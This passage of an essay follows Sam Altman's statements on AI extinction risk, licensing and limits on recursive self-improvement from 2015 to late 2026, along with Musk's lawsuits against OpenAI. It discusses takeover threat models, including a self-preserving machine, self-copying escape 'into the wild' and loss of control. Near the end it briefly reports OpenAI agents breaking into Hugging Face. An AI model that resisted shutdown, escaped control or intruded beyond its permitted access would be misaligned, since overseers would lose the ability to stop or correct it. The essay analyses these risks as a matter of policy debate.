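His remark about tools was a reasonable description of GPT-4, but Blumenthal had asked about a sentence on superhuman machines. A machine also doesn't have to be a creature to be dangerous in the way Altman described in 2015, when he wrote about programs that optimize a fitness function. He later told The Advocate, a magazine, that confusing tools with creatures was the biggest misconception about AI. He said a creature made a better film plot and that tools had risks of "a different shape". Christian, in *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Is Building AI "Creatures"*, thought this distinction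 a convenient story at a time when people feared for their jobs, and noted the growing interest in AI agents that act with some autonomy.

Two weeks after the hearing, on 30 May, Altman signed a much plainer warning. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, also signed by Hassabis, Dario Amodei and many others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared misuse could sign it alongside people who feared an indifferent machine. But Altman's signature shows that he still considered extinction a serious possibility and was willing to say so in public.

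### A licence for powerful AI

Altman was more specific at the hearing about what the government should do. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use AI "to kill all of us", and to name the rules they would make. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and independent experts to audit the results. Marcus also supported an agency. Montgomery didn't, and wanted existing bodies to regulate particular uses of AI.

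Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for what AI might become on the way to AGI, not for the models of 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman said the easiest way would be to base it on the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to base it on what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects.

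Much of this was already in his 2015 proposals: the new agency, regular checks on what companies' systems can do, outside review, and concern about slowing innovation. In both years he also wanted rules to extend beyond America, and in 2023 he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The licence was new in 2023. In 2015 he had expected much of the enforcement to come from investors' reluctance to break the law.

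One of the tests he suggested to Kennedy was whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". This was the closest he came at the hearing to describing the machine in his 2015 post, which had an interest in its own survival. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman wrote that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had already done a preliminary study of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously, at OpenAI's request.

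However, he had dropped the strictest of the 2015 safeguards, such as human approval for each round of self-improvement, along with the rule that the first SMI must not harm humanity. In 2023 he told Kennedy about tests that a model must pass "before it can be deployed into the world". Such tests might catch a dangerous product, but a machine capable of what he had described in 2015 could do its damage while still in the laboratory. His written proposal applied licensing or registration to the development of powerful models as well as their release, so an agency could have imposed safeguards during development, but he didn't say what they should be.

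## Lawsuits, reversals and new warnings, 2024 to 2026

On 29 February 2024, nine months after the Senate hearing, Elon Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in a San Francisco state court, using Altman's 2015 post as evidence against him. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit building AGI for the benefit of humanity, and would keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. Musk claimed that OpenAI broke this agreement in 2023 by keeping the design of GPT-4 secret and letting Microsoft build the model into Microsoft products.

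Musk wrote that Altman had "purported to share" his fears about AGI. As evidence, he quoted the opening of part 1, where Altman called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and the next sentence, where Altman wrote that other threats were more certain but unlikely to destroy every human. Musk cut Altman's example of an engineered virus but still quoted more than Senator Blumenthal had, enough to make clear that Altman did not mean unemployment.

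Later in the complaint, Musk quoted the posts again, citing Altman's phrase "sloppy, dangerous thinking" and, from part 2, his prediction that SMI would most likely come from very smart people with a lot of resources. Those quotations are fair, but another is misleading. According to Musk, Altman identified SMI as the greatest threat and then emphasised that, as a human, "I feel we should fight it." A reader will take "it" to mean SMI, as if Altman had promised to fight the technology he went on to build. In the post, "it" refers to the disappearance of the human species, which Altman had just described as in some sense evolution working as designed. Local News Matters' report on the suit, *Musk v. Altman*, joined the two quotations in the same way.

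The line may have appealed to Musk because of an old quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk recalled warning Page in 2013 that AI might make humans extinct. Page replied that this would merely be "the next stage of evolution" and called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own species. In his post, Altman partly agreed with Page about evolution but then sided with humans.

Musk never quoted Altman's sentence about the evil sci-fi version or his passage about a machine that does not care about people, and both would have fitted his case badly. Musk argued that AGI was especially dangerous "in the hands of a closed, for-profit company like Google", but an indifferent machine would be dangerous in anyone's hands. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and to order OpenAI to keep making its technology available to the public. If Altman's 2015 argument is right,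 publishing the design of a very powerful AI could be one of the riskiest things to do with it. Musk's version of the agreement allowed for secrecy on safety grounds, and in January 2016 he had replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever proposed sharing less.

OpenAI answered within a week in a blog post, complaining that Musk "sued us when we started making meaningful progress" (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*). In court, its lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). The agreement was a weak point in Musk's case. He had no signed document with that name, and pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

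### Did Altman feign his concern?

Musk withdrew the state suit that June, the day before a court was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he filed a new suit in federal court, in much harsher language (Fortune, 2024). The 83-page *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) accused Altman of having "feigned altruism" to get free start-up capital, and called the nonprofit the hook for a "long con". According to Legal Tech Monitor, the suit accused Altman of feigning shared concerns about the dangers of AI.

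Musk's legal claims explain the change. The first claim in his February lawsuit was breach of contract, which can happen even when people meant to keep the contract when they made it. The first claim in his August lawsuit was promissory fraud, which requires a promise that the other side never intended to keep, so Musk now had to argue that Altman was insincere from the start.

Musk's account of how Altman won him over began with early March 2015, when Altman asked him to help draft an open letter to the American government about regulating AI. Musk described this as Altman "testing the waters". He did not quote the post this time.

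The timing is compatible with Musk's theory. Altman published his two posts on 25 February and 2 March, days before he approached Musk or around the same time. Musk had promised $10 million for AI safety research that January, so the subject would have suited someone who wanted his money.

But a good deal of evidence suggests that Altman was sincere. He showed his drafts to people who knew the field well, and the posts contain arguments and doubts that a fundraiser wouldn't need, such as the footnote on simulating a brain. He was still talking about "lights out for all of us" in 2023, more than two years after Musk's last contribution, and he signed the extinction statement that May. A sceptic could answer that by then such warnings still helped OpenAI by making its products sound powerful. Public statements can't settle what someone privately believes, but the simplest reading is that Altman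 meant what he wrote.

Altman could also have believed his warning without being sincere about the nonprofit. A founder who believed that AI might kill everyone, and that his own lab had the best chance of preventing it, would have a strong motive to tell a rich donor whatever would get the lab started. So even proof that Altman had always planned to make money from OpenAI would not show that he had faked his fear of AI.

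### A verdict about dates

The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk said he had given OpenAI $38 million, although in both complaints he had put the figure at more than $44 million. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial sidetracked by the dangers of AI, which were the subject of Altman's post but not part of the legal claims.

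After three weeks of hearings, nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal explained. He argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jurors found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

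The jurors did not decide whether Altman had broken a promise, let alone whether he had really been afraid of AI in 2015. The verdict form shows that they answered only questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, and Michigan Public (2026) likewise reported that they had sidestepped the questions at the heart of the case. The case was decided on when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing, and Altman's post could not have helped either side on that point.

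Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* also quoted him as saying there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". No jury has decided whether they did. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

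### The lighter tone of 2025

Altman sounded much less worried while the suit was heading to trial. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would harm America's chances in the AI race to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked a different Senate panel for an agency to license powerful AI and for tests that models must pass before release. A licence is a form of prior approval, so he could easily be accused of reversing his position.

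The best defence of Altman is that Cruz loaded the question by calling the system heavy-handed. In 2023 Altman wanted licences for what AI might become, not for the models of the day, and in 2015 he had asked for rules that would slow innovation very little. One can support licensing the few most powerful systems and still oppose European-style approval for everything else.

That defence is weaker given what Altman published the next month. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and said humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. If he was right, the systems he had wanted to license would soon exist, and the case for an agency was getting stronger.

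He may instead have become less afraid. By June 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, and Altman said the approach to superintelligence had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". It is reasonable to take some reassurance from that experience, but his 2015 argument was about a machine that nobody could stop, and the good behaviour of chatbots that their makers can switch off is not much evidence about that.

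Altman's change of tone is clearest on subjects he wrote about in both 2015 and 2025. In 2015 recursive self-improvement was his main reason for thinking that progress might suddenly get out of control. In 2025 he thought AI tools that help researchers build better AI were already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he found this reassuringly gradual. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". In 2015 he also thought SMI was probably further off if it had to build killer robots without human help. By 2025 he expected robots that could run whole supply chains and build more robots.

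In 2015, Altman had worried that machines wouldn't care much about people. Ten years later, he wrote that people have an important advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and "don't care very much about machines". His point was that people would always find work worth doing for one another.

Altman's suggested path still began with solving alignment, in the ambitious sense of a robust guarantee about how AI systems will behave. Only then would the focus shift to making superintelligence cheap and widespread, without letting it become "too concentrated" in a few hands. He trusted society to learn from its mistakes once superintelligence was widespread, but that trust makes sense only if alignment has already worked, because nobody can learn from extinction. A robust guarantee is a very demanding standard, and he did not explain who would decide that developers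 had met it.

Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed. He wrote that the algorithms behind these feeds clearly understand people's short-term preferences and keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones. This is the argument from indifference on a small scale, since the program harms people without malice while optimizing its fitness function. But the harm is wasted evenings for a very large number of people, and this example alone gives readers no reason to fear for humanity's survival.

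### The warnings of autumn 2026

By September 2026 Altman was using starker language again. He wrote on X that AI progress "could go very badly" if people lost control of AI or if AI gave enormous power to one person, company or country. He called loss of control "unacceptable", wrote that OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", and wanted safety and alignment techniques to stay ahead of what models could do. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), which reported the post on 14 September, grouped Altman with Musk and Dario Amodei as AI chiefs who were now calling for a slowdown.

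Altman had held both fears since February 2015, when he wrote about them in posts nine days apart. In 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* presented them as two problems that he hoped to solve one after the other, as steps in a plan. The September post presented them as ways for everything to go wrong, but this was a change of emphasis more than a change of mind.

"Loss of control" includes the indifferent machine Altman described in 2015, but it is a broader and vaguer idea, because it describes what people would lose without explaining why a machine would harm them. Preventing it also conflicts with preventing concentrated power. If only a few groups may build the most powerful AI, those groups become very powerful, but if everyone may, the least careful developer can cause the disaster. Slate Star Codex had made the second point against OpenAI's founding plan in 2015. Altman acknowledged the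 tension when he wrote of a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control.

He went further in an interview released on 6 December on the a16z podcast, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Altman thought humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He predicted advances such as nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold. But he said he had "not super-high" confidence that developers could "push the button on full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, without anything going wrong for people. He said there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He thought such limits were more important than a rule giving the public access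 to new models before labs use them to automate research.

According to Sanders, Altman wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand them and predict what will happen. "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control," he said. He found this conclusion hard to accept because he was a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

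A limit on self-improvement would apply inside the laboratory, like the human approval Altman suggested in 2015 for each new version. His 2023 proposals lacked such a control and relied mostly on tests before release.

A limit on AI's intelligence relative to people is also a stronger measure than the one Altman proposed in 2015. Requiring human approval of each step would slow a machine's progress without capping it, and his rules for the first SMI assumed that someone would build it. A limit would keep AI from getting too far ahead of people for as long as it lasted. It is meant to ensure that people can still stop a machine if alignment fails to make it care about them. That is a sensible precaution when developers can't yet tell how well their alignment methods will hold up, and Altman had a recent example at his own company, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

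The practical difficulties are large. Intelligence is not one quantity, and a model may be far better than any person at mathematics but make foolish mistakes on other tasks, so regulators would need to choose what to measure. They would also need to catch any developer who ran a self-improving system in secret. Altman foresaw this problem in 2015, when he wanted regulators to look for such projects anywhere in the world. A limit on American companies alone would do little about a machine built in another country. If the limit applied to everyone, it would tend to protect whichever companies were ahead when it took effect, quite possibly including OpenAI.

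It also seems inconsistent with his testimony to Cruz. Only nineteen months earlier, Altman had said it would be disastrous for the government to check models before release, and deciding how intelligent a model may be is far greater interference. He could fairly reply that AI had changed a great deal in those months, and that he would limit only the most dangerous kind of progress. Still, he had now changed his position on government control twice since 2023, though his view of what could go wrong had changed much less.

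Altman did not expect the limit to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". He expected people to get better at understanding and working with AI as the models improved, which recalls his hope in 2015 that humans and machines would merge.
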